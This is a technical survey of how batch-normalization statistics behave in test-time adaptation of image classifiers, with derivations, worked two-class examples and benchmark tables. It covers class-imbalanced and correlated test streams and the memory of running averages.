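# Drift of Batch-Normalization Statistics on Long and Non-i.i.d. Test Streams

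## Batch normalization and the use of test data to refresh its statistics

Batch normalization (BN) is a layer in many image classifiers, usually placed right after a convolution. It subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by a standard deviation, both computed over many images, so that later layers receive numbers on a steady scale. A classifier normally stores the values from training and applies them to every later image, which works as long as those images resemble the training images. Fog, sensor noise or heavy compression breaks that resemblance.

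Since 2020, researchers have repaired much of the damage by re-estimating the mean and variance from the unlabelled test images. This is a form of test-time adaptation, which changes a trained model during use with only unlabelled test inputs. The repair takes very little computation and often helps a lot. However, it makes each prediction depend on the images that arrived recently, so an unusual run of images produces an unusual mean and variance.

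### The formula for one channel

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern, say an edge at some angle, appears at each position. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that treats every channel separately. Take a batch of $N$ images whose grids have $H$ rows and $W$ columns, and write $x_{nhw}$ for the value at row $h$, column $w$ of image $n$. For one channel the layer computes

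$$\mu = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} x_{nhw}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w}\left(x_{nhw}-\mu\right)^2$$

$$\hat{x}_{nhw} = \frac{x_{nhw}-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y_{nhw} = \gamma\,\hat{x}_{nhw}+\beta$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The affine parameters, scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, let the network undo the normalization where that helps. Setting $\gamma=\sigma$ and $\beta=\mu$ restores the original values (ignoring $\epsilon$). Gradient descent learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with the network's other weights. The layer measures the normalization statistics, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, instead of learning them.

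Because the sums run over images as well as positions, the output for one image depends on the other images in its batch. Layer norm and group norm avoid this by computing their statistics within a single image. Ioffe and Szegedy accepted the dependence during training, where it makes learning efficient, but called it "neither necessary nor desirable during inference", so they averaged the batch statistics over many training batches and froze the result. Software today usually keeps an exponential moving average during training and stores its final value. With frozen statistics, the layer is a fixed linear function, and the same image always gets the same output.

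### Why stored statistics stop fitting

Suppose, for illustration, that a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on the training images, and that fog changes these to mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. Normalizing with the stored values then gives a channel with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Training fitted all the later layers to inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their weights are poorly suited to these inputs, and their outputs shift too.

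Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, computed a distance between the stored statistics and the correct statistics for each kind of image corruption, averaged over the layers of a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer network). This distance closely tracked the network's error, especially within a single family of corruptions, such as noise or blur. The error also builds up with depth. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, found that refreshing the statistics of only the last BN layer did worse than refreshing none.

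### Three sources for the statistics at test time

The conservative choice is to keep the statistics from training, called the source statistics. Predictions stay deterministic, but when the test images change, nothing corrects the mismatch between them and the source statistics.

The opposite choice is to discard the source statistics and compute $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current test batch alone. Nado and colleagues call this prediction-time BN, and later papers mostly call it "BN adapt". Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also start from test-batch statistics. The estimate matches the current images, but it is only as good as the batch. Schneider and colleagues therefore proposed a blend for small batches:

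$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N_s}{N_s+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N_s+n}\,\mu_t$$

with the same weights for the variance. Here $\mu_s$ is the source mean, $\mu_t$ the mean of $n$ test images, and $N_s$ a "pseudo sample size" that says how many test images the source statistics are worth. With $N_s=16$ and a batch of eight, the source mean gets two thirds of the weight. They recommend an $N_s$ between 8 and 128 when there are fewer than 32 test images.

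The remaining choice is a running average over test batches:

$$\mu_t = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{t-1} + \alpha\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the newest batch and $\mu_t$ now means the average after batch $t$. A small $\alpha$ gives a smoother estimate that reacts slowly. Papers disagree about the symbol: Zhao, Chen and Xia (2023), in *DELTA*, attach $\alpha$ to the old average, so their setting of 0.95 is $\alpha=0.05$ in the formula above.

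It is easy to mistake which of these a program uses. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) point out in *Tempora* that BN layers in PyTorch have four modes, only one of which normalizes with stored statistics. Many test-time adaptation codebases clear the stored values at setup. Each BN layer then recomputes its statistics from every incoming batch, even after the user has nominally frozen the model, so the model's output still depends on the test batch.

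Sreeram and colleagues found a further problem when they restored true freezing. They gave six gradient-based methods one second of extra computing time per corruption, enough to adapt on between 7 and 53 of 781 batches, and then froze the models with whatever running statistics they had gathered. Five of the six fell to 0.1% accuracy, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, because they had not seen enough data for a usable average. The sixth had kept its source running statistics and held 32.2%.

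### What refreshing gains on a well-shuffled stream

Most experiments use three benchmarks of artificially degraded images, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C each start from 10,000 small test images, with 10 classes in the first and 100 in the second. ImageNet-C starts from 50,000 larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Each benchmark applies 15 types of corruption (noise, blur, weather effects, and digital damage such as JPEG compression) at five severities. The classifier trains only on clean images.

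Comparing figures from different papers requires care because some authors average over all five corruption severities and others use only the worst. Some report accuracy and others report error. ImageNet-C also has its own measure, the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides the model's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, a 2012 network, and averages the ratios. An mCE of 62% means that the model's error is on average 62% of AlexNet's, not that 62% of its answers are wrong.

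The table gives results on streams in random order, with one corruption at a time.

| Experiment | Benchmark | Measure | Source statistics | Test-batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues, 2020 | ImageNet-C, all severities | mCE (lower is better) | 76.7% | 62.2% |
| Schneider and colleagues, 2020 | ImageNet-C, all severities | accuracy | 39.2% | 50.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR10-C, severity 5 | error | 40.8% | 17.3% |
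| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR100-C, severity 5 | error | 67.2% | 42.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR100-C, severity 5 | accuracy | 53.5% | 64.3% |
| Sreeram and colleagues, 2026 | ImageNet-C, severity 5 | accuracy | 18.2% | 31.7% |

Schneider and colleagues estimated the statistics from all 50,000 images of a corruption before predicting, which is a favorable setup. With batches of eight and the blend above, they still reached an mCE of 65.0%. In concurrent work, Nado and colleagues got 60.28% with batches of 100. The basic finding has held up from 2020 to 2026 across several laboratories and networks. Computing test-batch statistics also adds little time; Sreeram and colleagues measured an increase from 38.7 to 41.1 milliseconds per batch.

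When Schneider and colleagues computed a ResNet-50's normalization statistics from test images alone, they needed about eight images to beat the unadapted model, and most of the gain had arrived by 32. Nado and colleagues computed statistics from the first batch of 500 images of each corruption and reused them for all later batches, and performance dropped only marginally. The benefit therefore comes mostly from statistics that suit the kind of corruption, and those of the exact batch add little, which is why a running average is sensible. On CIFAR100-C in random order, Zhao and colleagues found that a running average gave 64.8% accuracy, against 64.3% for the current batch alone.

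Refreshing the statistics lowers accuracy when the stored values are already right for the test images, because a batch is a noisier sample than the whole training set. On clean CIFAR100 images, test-batch statistics lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.1% in the 2023 experiments. On ImageNet-v2, a newly collected test set that closely imitates the original, Nado and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 62.02% to 58.32%.

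Large-scale pre-training can also remove the benefit. For a network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, Schneider and colleagues found that refreshing the statistics raised the mCE slightly, from 45.7% to 47.3%. Averages can hide drops in accuracy on individual corruptions. In the 2026 ImageNet-C runs, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 49.1% on pixelated images but fell from 17.9% to 15.1% on defocus blur.

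### Learning from the model's own predictions

Refreshing the statistics does not change the network's learned parameters, whereas entropy minimization also retrains $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during use. The entropy of a prediction, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes $c$. With ten classes, an even spread gives 2.30, while 90% on one class and the rest shared equally gives 0.54. Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, normalizes with test-batch statistics, makes its predictions, and then takes one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the entropy, so each step takes effect from the next batch. The method is justified empirically by the finding that predictions with lower entropy were more often correct on CIFAR100-C. Compared with refreshing the statistics alone, Tent cut the error from 17.3% to 14.3% on CIFAR10-C and from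 42.6% to 37.3% on CIFAR100-C. Newer methods had overtaken it by 2026, when Sreeram and colleagues measured 42.9% accuracy for Tent and 49.1% for the best of its successors on ImageNet-C at severity 5.

A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, used as if it were the true label. If the model assigns 95% to "cat", the update raises the probability of "cat" further. The usual version skips any image whose top probability falls below a threshold and minimizes $-\log p$ of the predicted class on the rest. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, this gave 15.7% error on CIFAR10-C and 41.2% on CIFAR100-C, slightly worse than Tent. When a prediction is wrong, the model trains on a wrong label. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, list the resulting accumulation of errors as one of the two main risks of adapting for a long time, along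 with forgetting what the source model knew.

An adapted model collapses when it assigns nearly all inputs to one or a few classes. Both objectives allow this, since the predictions of a model that outputs "cat" with certainty for every input have zero entropy and match all of its own pseudo-labels. Wang and colleagues recognized this risk for single images and tried to prevent it by optimizing shared parameters over a whole batch, which presumably helps less when nearly all of the batch belongs to one class.

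Predictions can be lopsided well before collapse, even on a shuffled stream. Zhao and colleagues counted predictions on the noisy images of CIFAR100-C, where every class has 100 images. The source model predicted its most predicted class 956 more times than its least predicted one. Refreshing the statistics with a running average cut the gap to 122. Adding entropy minimization widened it to 270, even though accuracy rose from 58.0% to 62.2%.

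### Kinds of test stream

All the gains above come from i.i.d. streams, in which each image is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Nado and colleagues state this as an assumption, and Wang and colleagues shuffled their data. Real streams can violate this assumption in two ways. The images' appearance can change while the correct label for any given image stays the same (covariate shift), or the class proportions can change (label shift). Xiao and Snoek (2024) note in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* that the large majority of methods address only covariate shift.

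In a class-imbalanced stream, images are drawn independently, but some classes are more common than others throughout. Zhao and colleagues set the imbalance by the ratio of the rarest class to the most common, for instance 0.05. In a temporally correlated stream, images of the same class tend to arrive together, so nearly every batch may be skewed even when the full stream is balanced. In this case, test-batch statistics can do worse than the source statistics.

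The other departures concern the domain, a set of images that share one kind of shift, such as fog. In a changing-domain stream, one domain follows another without any signal that the domain has changed. Continual evaluation keeps the model's adapted state when the domain changes, while episodic evaluation resets the model to the source model before each new corruption. In a mixed-domain stream, several domains occur within the same batch, so no single mean and variance suits all the images. A stream can combine these properties. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, treat distribution shift and temporal correlation as separate dimensions of a stream, and show that correlation reduces the effective number of independent images in a batch.

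Researchers usually simulate a correlated test stream by reordering a benchmark with a Dirichlet distribution. Zhao and colleagues divide the stream into ten consecutive pieces. For each class, they draw ten random shares that sum to one and send the corresponding fraction of the class's images to each piece. The parameter $\delta$ ($\rho$ in their paper) sets how uneven the shares are. Each piece receives 10% of a class's images on average whatever the value of $\delta$, but the standard deviation is about 9 percentage points at $\delta=1$ and 21 points at $\delta=0.1$. At very small values, almost the whole class lands in a single piece. The spread also depends on the number of pieces, so the same $\delta$ in two papers need not mean equally long runs of one class.

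Video provides correlated test streams without simulation, because an object usually stays in view for many frames. Zhao and colleagues built one such stream from 1,686 YouTube videos, cut into 49,006 segments with 21 object categories. The stream is also class-imbalanced.

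## How an unbalanced or correlated batch biases the mean and variance

The mean and variance of a channel over a test batch depend on imaging conditions, such as fog or sensor noise, and on which classes are in the batch. When the statistics are re-estimated on a batch whose class mix differs from the one in training, normalization removes part of the signal that later layers use to tell the classes apart.

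### The class mix inside the two statistics

Sort the values of one channel by the class of the image they come from. Let class $k$ supply a share $\pi_k$ of the batch, and let its values have mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. The batch mean is the weighted average of the class means:

$$\mu = \sum_k \pi_k\,\mu_k$$

For the variance, start with the average of the squared values. Within class $k$ this is $\sigma_k^2+\mu_k^2$, so over the whole batch it is $\sum_k \pi_k(\sigma_k^2+\mu_k^2)$. Subtracting $\mu^2$ and rearranging gives

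$$\sigma^2 = \sum_k \pi_k\,\sigma_k^2 \;+\; \sum_k \pi_k\,(\mu_k-\mu)^2$$

The batch variance is the average variance within classes plus the variance of the class means around the batch mean. *Un-Mixing Test-Time Normalization Statistics* (Tomar, Vray et al., 2024) uses the same formulas with equal class weights to define the statistics of a label-balanced stream. The right reference for a model is the class mix of its training set, because its later layers were trained on features normalized under that mix.

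If every image in the batch belongs to class $j$, the batch mean equals $\mu_j$, the between-class variance is zero, and the layer outputs $(x-\mu_j)/\sigma_j$ before the affine parameters are applied. This output has mean zero for every $j$, so a batch of cats and a batch of trucks have the same average in every channel after normalization. Normalization thus removes the difference between the class averages, which the later layers need, and leaves only the variation within each class.

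Dividing by the batch standard deviation makes this worse. A channel that separates the classes well has a large between-class variance, which a one-class batch removes. Its standard deviation is then much smaller, so the division magnifies the remaining variation. Channels that carry no class information keep their old scale, so the division amplifies noise most in the channels that have lost the most signal.

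### A worked example with two classes

In a single-channel example with two classes, values from class A are normally distributed with mean +1 and values from class B with mean −1, both with variance 1. The classifier predicts A if the normalized value is positive. The sign of $(x-\mu)/\sigma$ depends only on whether $x$ exceeds $\mu$, so the batch mean is the decision threshold. If a share $\pi$ of the batch comes from A, that threshold is $2\pi-1$.

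| Share of A in the batch | Mean | Variance | Error on A | Error on B | Overall error | Share predicted A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 50% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.84 | 27.4% | 8.1% | 21.6% | 53.2% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.36 | 42.1% | 3.6% | 38.2% | 52.5% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 50% | none present | 50% | 50% |

The 15.9% error in the balanced batch comes from the overlap of the two classes, and no threshold can do better. In an all-A batch, the threshold sits in the middle of class A, so the classifier is right only half the time. When 90% of the batch is class A, that class has a much higher error rate than in the balanced batch, while the rare class has a lower one.

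The last column shows a problem for anyone who monitors such a system. When 90% of the batch is class A, only 52.5% of the predictions are A, so the batch looks almost balanced. With the source statistics, 77.3% of the predictions would be A, which is much closer to the truth. Test-batch statistics push the predictions toward the training mix, so a method that estimates the class mix by counting predictions starts from a badly wrong number.

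An image with the value 0.5 is classified as A in the balanced batch and as B in the batch that is 90% A, so its predicted label depends on the other images in the batch. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) treats normalizing with the evaluation batch as a form of adaptation to the test data and forbids it for every method in its main evaluation protocol.

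### Fog and class mix look the same

Suppose fog multiplies every value in the channel by $a$ and adds $b$. Normalizing with test-batch statistics cancels both changes exactly, which is why it works so well on shuffled streams. However, fog and a change in class mix can produce the same mean and variance. In the example, a balanced batch under fog with $a=1/\sqrt{2}$ and $b=1$ has mean 1 and variance 1, and so does a fog-free batch of pure A. Subtracting 1 is correct for the foggy batch but wrong for the pure batch, where the threshold should stay at 0, so any rule based only on the mean and variance must get one of the cases wrong.

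Whether refreshing the statistics still helps depends on which distortion is larger. Suppose 90% of every batch comes from one class, which is A in half of the batches and B in the other half, and fog adds $b$ to the channel without rescaling it. Test-batch statistics give 38.2% error for any $b$. The source statistics give 15.9% without fog and reach 38.2% only when $b$ is about 1.7, or 1.2 times the channel's standard deviation in training. For smaller $b$, the unadapted model has lower error. A real network has thousands of channels with shifts of different sizes, so the example doesn't give a practical threshold, but it explains why the same correlated stream can greatly increase one model's error and barely change that of another whose source statistics were already far off.

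### How many images a one-class batch is worth

In the same example, with each image contributing one value, a batch of 64 images from one randomly chosen class estimates the overall mean of 0 about as accurately as two independent images would. The total variance is 2, so the mean of $n$ independent images has an expected squared error of $2/n$. The single-class batch has a mean near +1 or −1, so its expected squared error is $1+1/64$. The two errors are equal when $n\approx 1.97$.

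This number is the effective sample size, and survey statisticians use the same formula for samples that come in clusters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the fraction of the channel's variance that lies between classes, which is one half in the example. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ levels off at $1/\rho$, so in the example a one-class batch of a million images is equivalent to only two independent images. With $\rho=0.1$, 64 images of one class are equivalent to about nine, and the limit is ten. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, test-batch statistics beat the unadapted model only with about eight or more independent images, so a single-class batch of 64 can easily be too small.

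The bias is probably worse for video than this calculation suggests. Consecutive frames usually show the same car, not just the same class, so the batch misses most of the variation among cars as well. The within-class term of the variance then shrinks along with the between-class term.

Zhou and colleagues proved a related result in 2026 for the gradients that update a model's parameters. In their theory, a correlated batch of size $B$ counts as $B/C_\phi$ independent images, where

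$$C_\phi = 1+\frac{4\sqrt{\varrho}}{1-\sqrt{\varrho}}$$

and $\varrho$, between 0 and 1, bounds how slowly the dependence between items fades with their distance in the stream. At $\varrho=0.25$, a batch of 64 counts as about 13, and at $\varrho=0.81$ as fewer than two. They derived this from an upper bound on the variance, so the actual loss may be smaller. Their model also assumes that dependence does fade, which means that a longer batch always helps in proportion. A batch that never leaves its class breaks that assumption and runs into the ceiling of $1/\rho$.

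### Which classes and layers suffer most

Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, tested the extreme case, batches of 500 images from a single class, on a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10. Test-batch statistics lowered accuracy from 95.0% to about 20% on clean images, where there was no shift to correct, and from 59.2% to 17% across the corruptions at severity 5. Chance accuracy is 10%. Accuracy ended up nearly the same on clean and badly degraded images, as one would expect if the class mix causes the loss.

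They also measured accuracy class by class after adapting to a one-class batch. The class that filled the batch lost by far the most accuracy, while rare or absent classes lost little or even gained slightly, much as B gained in the example above. They explain this by the geometry of a well-trained network's last layers, where images of each class form a tight cluster and the cluster centers point in roughly perpendicular directions. Subtracting the cat center moves cat images back along the direction that identifies them as cats. It hardly changes the "truck" score of a truck image, because the two directions are nearly perpendicular.

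Skewed batches do less harm in the early layers. Vianna and colleagues applied test-batch statistics only up to a chosen layer and varied that cutoff. With class-skewed batches of clean images, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster as the cutoff approached the output. With noisy images, a cutoff between layers 8 and 15 gave higher accuracy than the source model on balanced batches and often on skewed ones too. This fits the formula for effective sample size. Early channels respond to edges and textures that many classes share, so $\rho$ is small and a skewed batch still gives a usable estimate. Late channels respond to particular classes, so $\rho$ is larger.

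### Correlated streams in the 2022 NOTE experiments

Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) made the problem widely known in *NOTE* by comparing shuffled and correlated test streams. They trained a ResNet18 on clean images and tested it at corruption severity 5 in batches of 64. For CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C, they made the correlated streams with a Dirichlet distribution at $\delta=0.1$. ImageNet-C has only 50 images per class for each corruption, too few for that procedure, so they sorted the stream by class. Each batch then contains only two or three of the 1,000 classes.

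They added three naturally correlated streams. KITTI is a driving dataset of consecutive video frames, which they cropped to the largest labelled object and overlaid with simulated heavy rain. HARTH and ExtraSensory contain motion-sensor recordings of people going about their day, and small convolutional networks with BN layers classify the activity. The table gives the error, averaged over three runs.

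| Stream | Source model | Test-batch statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C, shuffled | 42.3% | 21.6% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR10-C, correlated | 42.3% | 73.4% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR100-C, shuffled | 66.6% | 46.6% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR100-C, correlated | 66.6% | 65.0% | 66.9% |
| ImageNet-C, shuffled | 86.1% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| ImageNet-C, sorted by class | 86.1% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| KITTI with rain | 12.3% | 35.4% | 39.6% |
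| HARTH | 62.6% | 68.6% | 64.1% |
| ExtraSensory | 50.2% | 56.0% | 56.0% |

On CIFAR10-C, normalizing with test-batch statistics halved the error, but raised it by 31 points when the same images were reordered into a correlated stream. The results for individual corruptions suggest that the class mix caused the increase. On the correlated stream, the source model's error ranged from 8.5% on brightened images to 75.3% on impulse noise. With test-batch statistics, the error stayed between 68.7% and 78.9% across all 15 corruptions and was higher than the source model's on each one.

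Most of the damage on CIFAR10-C comes from the statistics. Tent's extra step lowered error by 2.8 points on the shuffled stream and raised it by 3.0 on the correlated one, but the correlated runs had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so the extra harm is uncertain. On KITTI, the runs varied by only a few tenths of a point, so Tent's extra 4.2 points of error are real. Tent's ImageNet-C results match those of test-batch statistics to the decimal on both streams, which suggests that the gradient steps had almost no effect in that setup.

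CIFAR100-C looks like an exception, since test-batch statistics still did slightly better than the source model. The source model already misclassified two thirds of the images, so there was less accuracy to lose. With 100 classes in the dataset, each stretch of the stream probably also contains a wider mix of them.

The KITTI result is the clearest warning for practice. The source model's error was 7.4% on dry images and 12.3% in simulated rain. Refreshing the statistics to recover those five points instead raised the error by another 23 points. The evidence from the two sensor datasets is weaker. On HARTH, the source model's error varied by 8.5 points between runs, more than the 6-point increase from refreshing. Gong and colleagues did not report results for shuffled versions of these real streams, so they infer the role of correlation from the resemblance to the synthetic results.

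They varied $\delta$ on CIFAR10-C to test how the strength of the correlation affects error. As $\delta$ fell and the runs of one class grew longer, the error of most existing methods rose. The error of their own method, which changes both the normalization layer and the choice of images for adaptation, stayed about the same.

### Measurements since 2022

Tomar and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2024 with larger networks on correlated streams. Test-batch statistics gave 76.0% error on CIFAR10-C, against 43.5% for the source model, and 81.6% on CIFAR100-C, against 46.5%. On ImageNet-C the two were nearly equal, at 83.2% and 82.0% respectively. In the 2022 experiments, by contrast, test-batch statistics had slightly reduced the error on CIFAR100-C. The source model was much more accurate in 2024, which left more room for the error to rise, and the higher error with test-batch statistics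 suggests that the stream was also more strongly correlated.

The most recent test uses PACS, a dataset of seven object classes in photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, trained a ResNet-50 on the photos and tested it on the other three domains in batches of 64. Their adapted model used test-batch statistics and averaged its predictions over each image and its mirror image. It reached 60.56% accuracy when images arrived in random order, but only 22.58% when images of the same class arrived together. The unchanged source model reached 50.88%. Mirror averaging cannot explain the 38-point drop, because both runs used it.

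Class imbalance does similar harm even without correlation in time. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists it among the conditions that destabilize test-time adaptation, because it biases BN statistics toward some classes. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) tested three networks on field data, transferring each between three collections of leaf photographs for six transfers per network. It measured how recomputing the BN statistics on the new collection changed macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses and gives every disease equal weight. ResNet50 lost 0.119 on average and improved in none of its six transfers. EfficientNet-B0 lost 0.060 on average and improved in two. MobileNetV2 gained 0.013 on average and improved in three.

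The loss tended to be larger where the class shares of the two collections differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.621. This supports the mixture formula, though the 18 points reuse the same six pairs of collections, so they are weaker evidence than 18 separate ones. The paper describes the harm as uniform, but its own figures for MobileNetV2 contradict this. It also attributes the greater harm in ResNet50 to depth and the number of BN layers, which is doubtful because the standard MobileNetV2 has 52 BN layers and ResNet50 has 53.

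### What a larger batch can and cannot fix

Gong and colleagues tried six batch sizes on the correlated CIFAR10-C stream and found that most existing methods recovered as the batch grew. A larger batch covers more runs, so its class mix is closer to that of the whole stream. Suppose each run in the two-class example lasts 100 images and has a random class. A batch of 64 from inside one run is then about as informative as two independent images, while a batch of 1,000 spans ten runs and is about as informative as 20. The gain comes from the number of runs in the batch, and the number of images matters little beyond that.

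In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, class order affected accuracy far more than batch size did. With shuffled classes, raising the batch size from 16 to 128 increased accuracy only from 58.49% to 59.87%. Sorting the classes at a fixed batch size lowered accuracy by more than 25 times that gain. In the 2024 CIFAR-10 experiments, even batches of 500 did not protect the model when every image in a batch came from a single class.

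Persistent imbalance is harder to correct. In a correlated stream that is balanced overall, one batch may be skewed toward cats and a later one toward trucks, so a long enough batch averages out the errors. If cats make up 90% of the whole stream, every batch is skewed toward cats, and more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong mean. The rice-leaf statistics were harmful even though they came from a whole set of images at once.

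Larger batches also take longer to fill. At 30 frames per second, a camera takes about two seconds to fill a batch of 64 and 33 seconds to fill one of 1,000, and the first image must wait that long for its prediction unless the system uses older statistics. Memory use grows with batch size. Methods that update parameters once per batch learn more slowly, since 10,000 images allow 157 updates at a batch size of 64 and only ten at 1,000. A long batch is also more likely to span a change of domain, such as from a dry road to a wet one. A running average avoids the wait by combining many small batches over time, but old batches continue to affect its estimates.

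## What a running average remembers over a long stream

A running average combines the statistics of many batches, so a single batch containing only cats shifts the normalization slightly instead of determining it. The average can correct most of the distortion that a correlated stream causes in test-batch statistics, provided the runs of one class are short compared with the average's memory.

### The weight left on an old batch

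As before, a channel's running mean after batch $t$ is $m_t = (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1} + \alpha\,m_{\text{batch}}$. Substituting this rule into itself turns the running mean into a weighted sum of all past batches:

$$m_t = (1-\alpha)^t\,m_0 + \alpha\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}(1-\alpha)^k\,b_{t-k}$$

Here $b_j$ is the mean of batch $j$ and $m_0$ is the starting value. A batch enters with weight $\alpha$, and $k$ batches later it has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$. This weight has a half-life of $\ln 2 / (-\ln(1-\alpha))$ batches.

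| α | Half-life | Batches until a tenth of the weight remains | Independent batches with the same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 22 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 45 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 229 | 199 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,301 | 1,999 |

The running average decays by a fixed factor with each batch, so at a fixed $\alpha$, smaller batches shorten its memory in images. At $\alpha=0.05$, the half-life is about 2,700 images with batches of 200, but only about 216 with batches of 16.

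The starting value matters because it initially has all the weight, and each later batch gets only $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.05$, the starting value still has about half the weight after 14 batches. Zhao and colleagues normally start from the first test batch, which is risky if that batch is unrepresentative. They also compared this with starting from the source statistics, on a shuffled CIFAR100-C stream with gradient updates switched on. Starting from the first batch gave higher accuracy with batches of 128 (69.8% against 69.1%), but starting from the source statistics was better with single images (69.1% against 65.4%).

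The YouTube stream experiment uses $\alpha=0.001$. The stream has 49,006 segments, or about 245 batches of 200, so the starting value still has 78% of the weight at the end and largely determines the statistics.

### Noise against lag

A small $\alpha$ reduces noise. If each batch is an independent draw from the same distribution, the running mean has $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ times the variance of a single batch mean. At $\alpha=0.05$ that is 1/39, the same reduction as averaging 39 batches equally. *Towards Stabilizing Batch Statistics in Backward Propagation of Batch Normalization* (2020) proves that, under mild conditions, moving averages in small-batch training vary less than batch statistics but have a small bias.

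A running average does more harm when the distribution changes. In the two-class example, suppose fog adds 1 to every value for a long time and then clears, with both classes equally common throughout. When it clears, the running mean is still 1, but the correct threshold is 0. The error jumps from 15.9% to 26.1%, and after 14 clear batches at $\alpha=0.05$ it is still 18.6%, whereas test-batch statistics would have adjusted at once.

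On the benchmarks, this lag can last for much of a domain. One CIFAR corruption has 10,000 images, or 50 batches of 200. If the average carries over from one corruption to the next, earlier corruptions account for 35% of its weight at $\alpha=0.05$ and 78% at $\alpha=0.01$, averaged over those 50 batches.

*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) reports a similar problem early in training, when the exponential average accurately represents neither the batch statistics nor the population statistics. The network is presumably changing fastest then, so the average describes features that the current weights no longer produce.

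Zhao and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 using validation data, such as corruption types outside the benchmark's 15. Adaptation was unstable when the memory was too short and slow when it was too long, but results were reasonable over a wide range in between. They ran this check at $\delta=0.5$, a moderate level of correlation, so it provides little evidence about very long runs.

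### Runs of one class that outlast the memory

Now consider a change in class mix without fog. In the two-class example, the running mean starts at the correct value of 0, with $\alpha=0.05$. After 20 batches that contain only class A, it has risen to $1-0.95^{20}=0.64$. The error on class A has risen from 15.9% to 36.0%, which is still better than the 50% that test-batch statistics would give.

When the stream then becomes balanced, the threshold of 0.64 gives 20.5% error instead of 15.9%. After 14 balanced batches, the mean has fallen to 0.31 and the error to 17.0%. The error recovers faster than the mean because small offsets from the best threshold add very little error.

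With $\alpha=0.01$, the same 20 batches move the mean only to 0.18, and the error on the balanced stream is 16.3%. The long memory helps here because the run is short relative to the half-life. A run of 100 all-A batches would take this average to 0.63 as well.

The next table covers a long stream that alternates between runs of pure A and runs of pure B, at $\alpha=0.05$. Each batch enters the average before the model classifies it.

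| Length of each run | Run length in half-lives | Running mean swings between | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 batch | 0.07 | ±0.03 | 16.5% |
| 5 batches | 0.4 | ±0.13 | 16.7% |
| 20 batches | 1.5 | ±0.47 | 19.3% |
| 50 batches | 3.7 | ±0.86 | 28.0% |
| 100 batches | 7.4 | ±0.99 | 37.4% |
| 500 batches | 37 | ±1.00 | 47.4% |

Test-batch statistics give 50% error in every row. Runs shorter than a half-life do almost no harm, but over very long runs the running average is little better than the current batch's statistics.

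The error for runs of 20 batches averages 19.3%, but it is only 8.1% on the first batch after a switch and 29.9% on the last batch of the run. The first batch does well because, after a run of A, the threshold sits on A's side, which happens to favor B. With many classes there is no reason to expect this benefit, so the table probably understates the running average's error in that setting.

Neither changing $\alpha$ nor using larger batches helps when the class imbalance never ends. The resulting loss in accuracy depends on how the imbalance is spread over the classes. Zhao and colleagues made the most common of the 100 CIFAR100-C classes 20 times as frequent as the rarest, but kept the order random. With test-batch statistics, accuracy averaged over classes fell only from 64.6% on the balanced stream to 64.2%.

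### The variance stays too low

A running average can get the mean right and the variance wrong. In the alternating stream with one-batch runs, the batch means are +1 and −1, which average to about 0, the correct value. But every batch contains one class, so every batch variance is 1, and so is their running average, while the variance over the whole stream is 2.

The missing part is the variance of the batch means, the counterpart of the between-class term within a batch. Averaging the batch variances leaves it out however long the memory is. The usual small-sample correction, which multiplies a batch variance by $n/(n-1)$, doesn't recover it either, because it adds only 1.6% for a batch of 64 images and half the variance is missing here.

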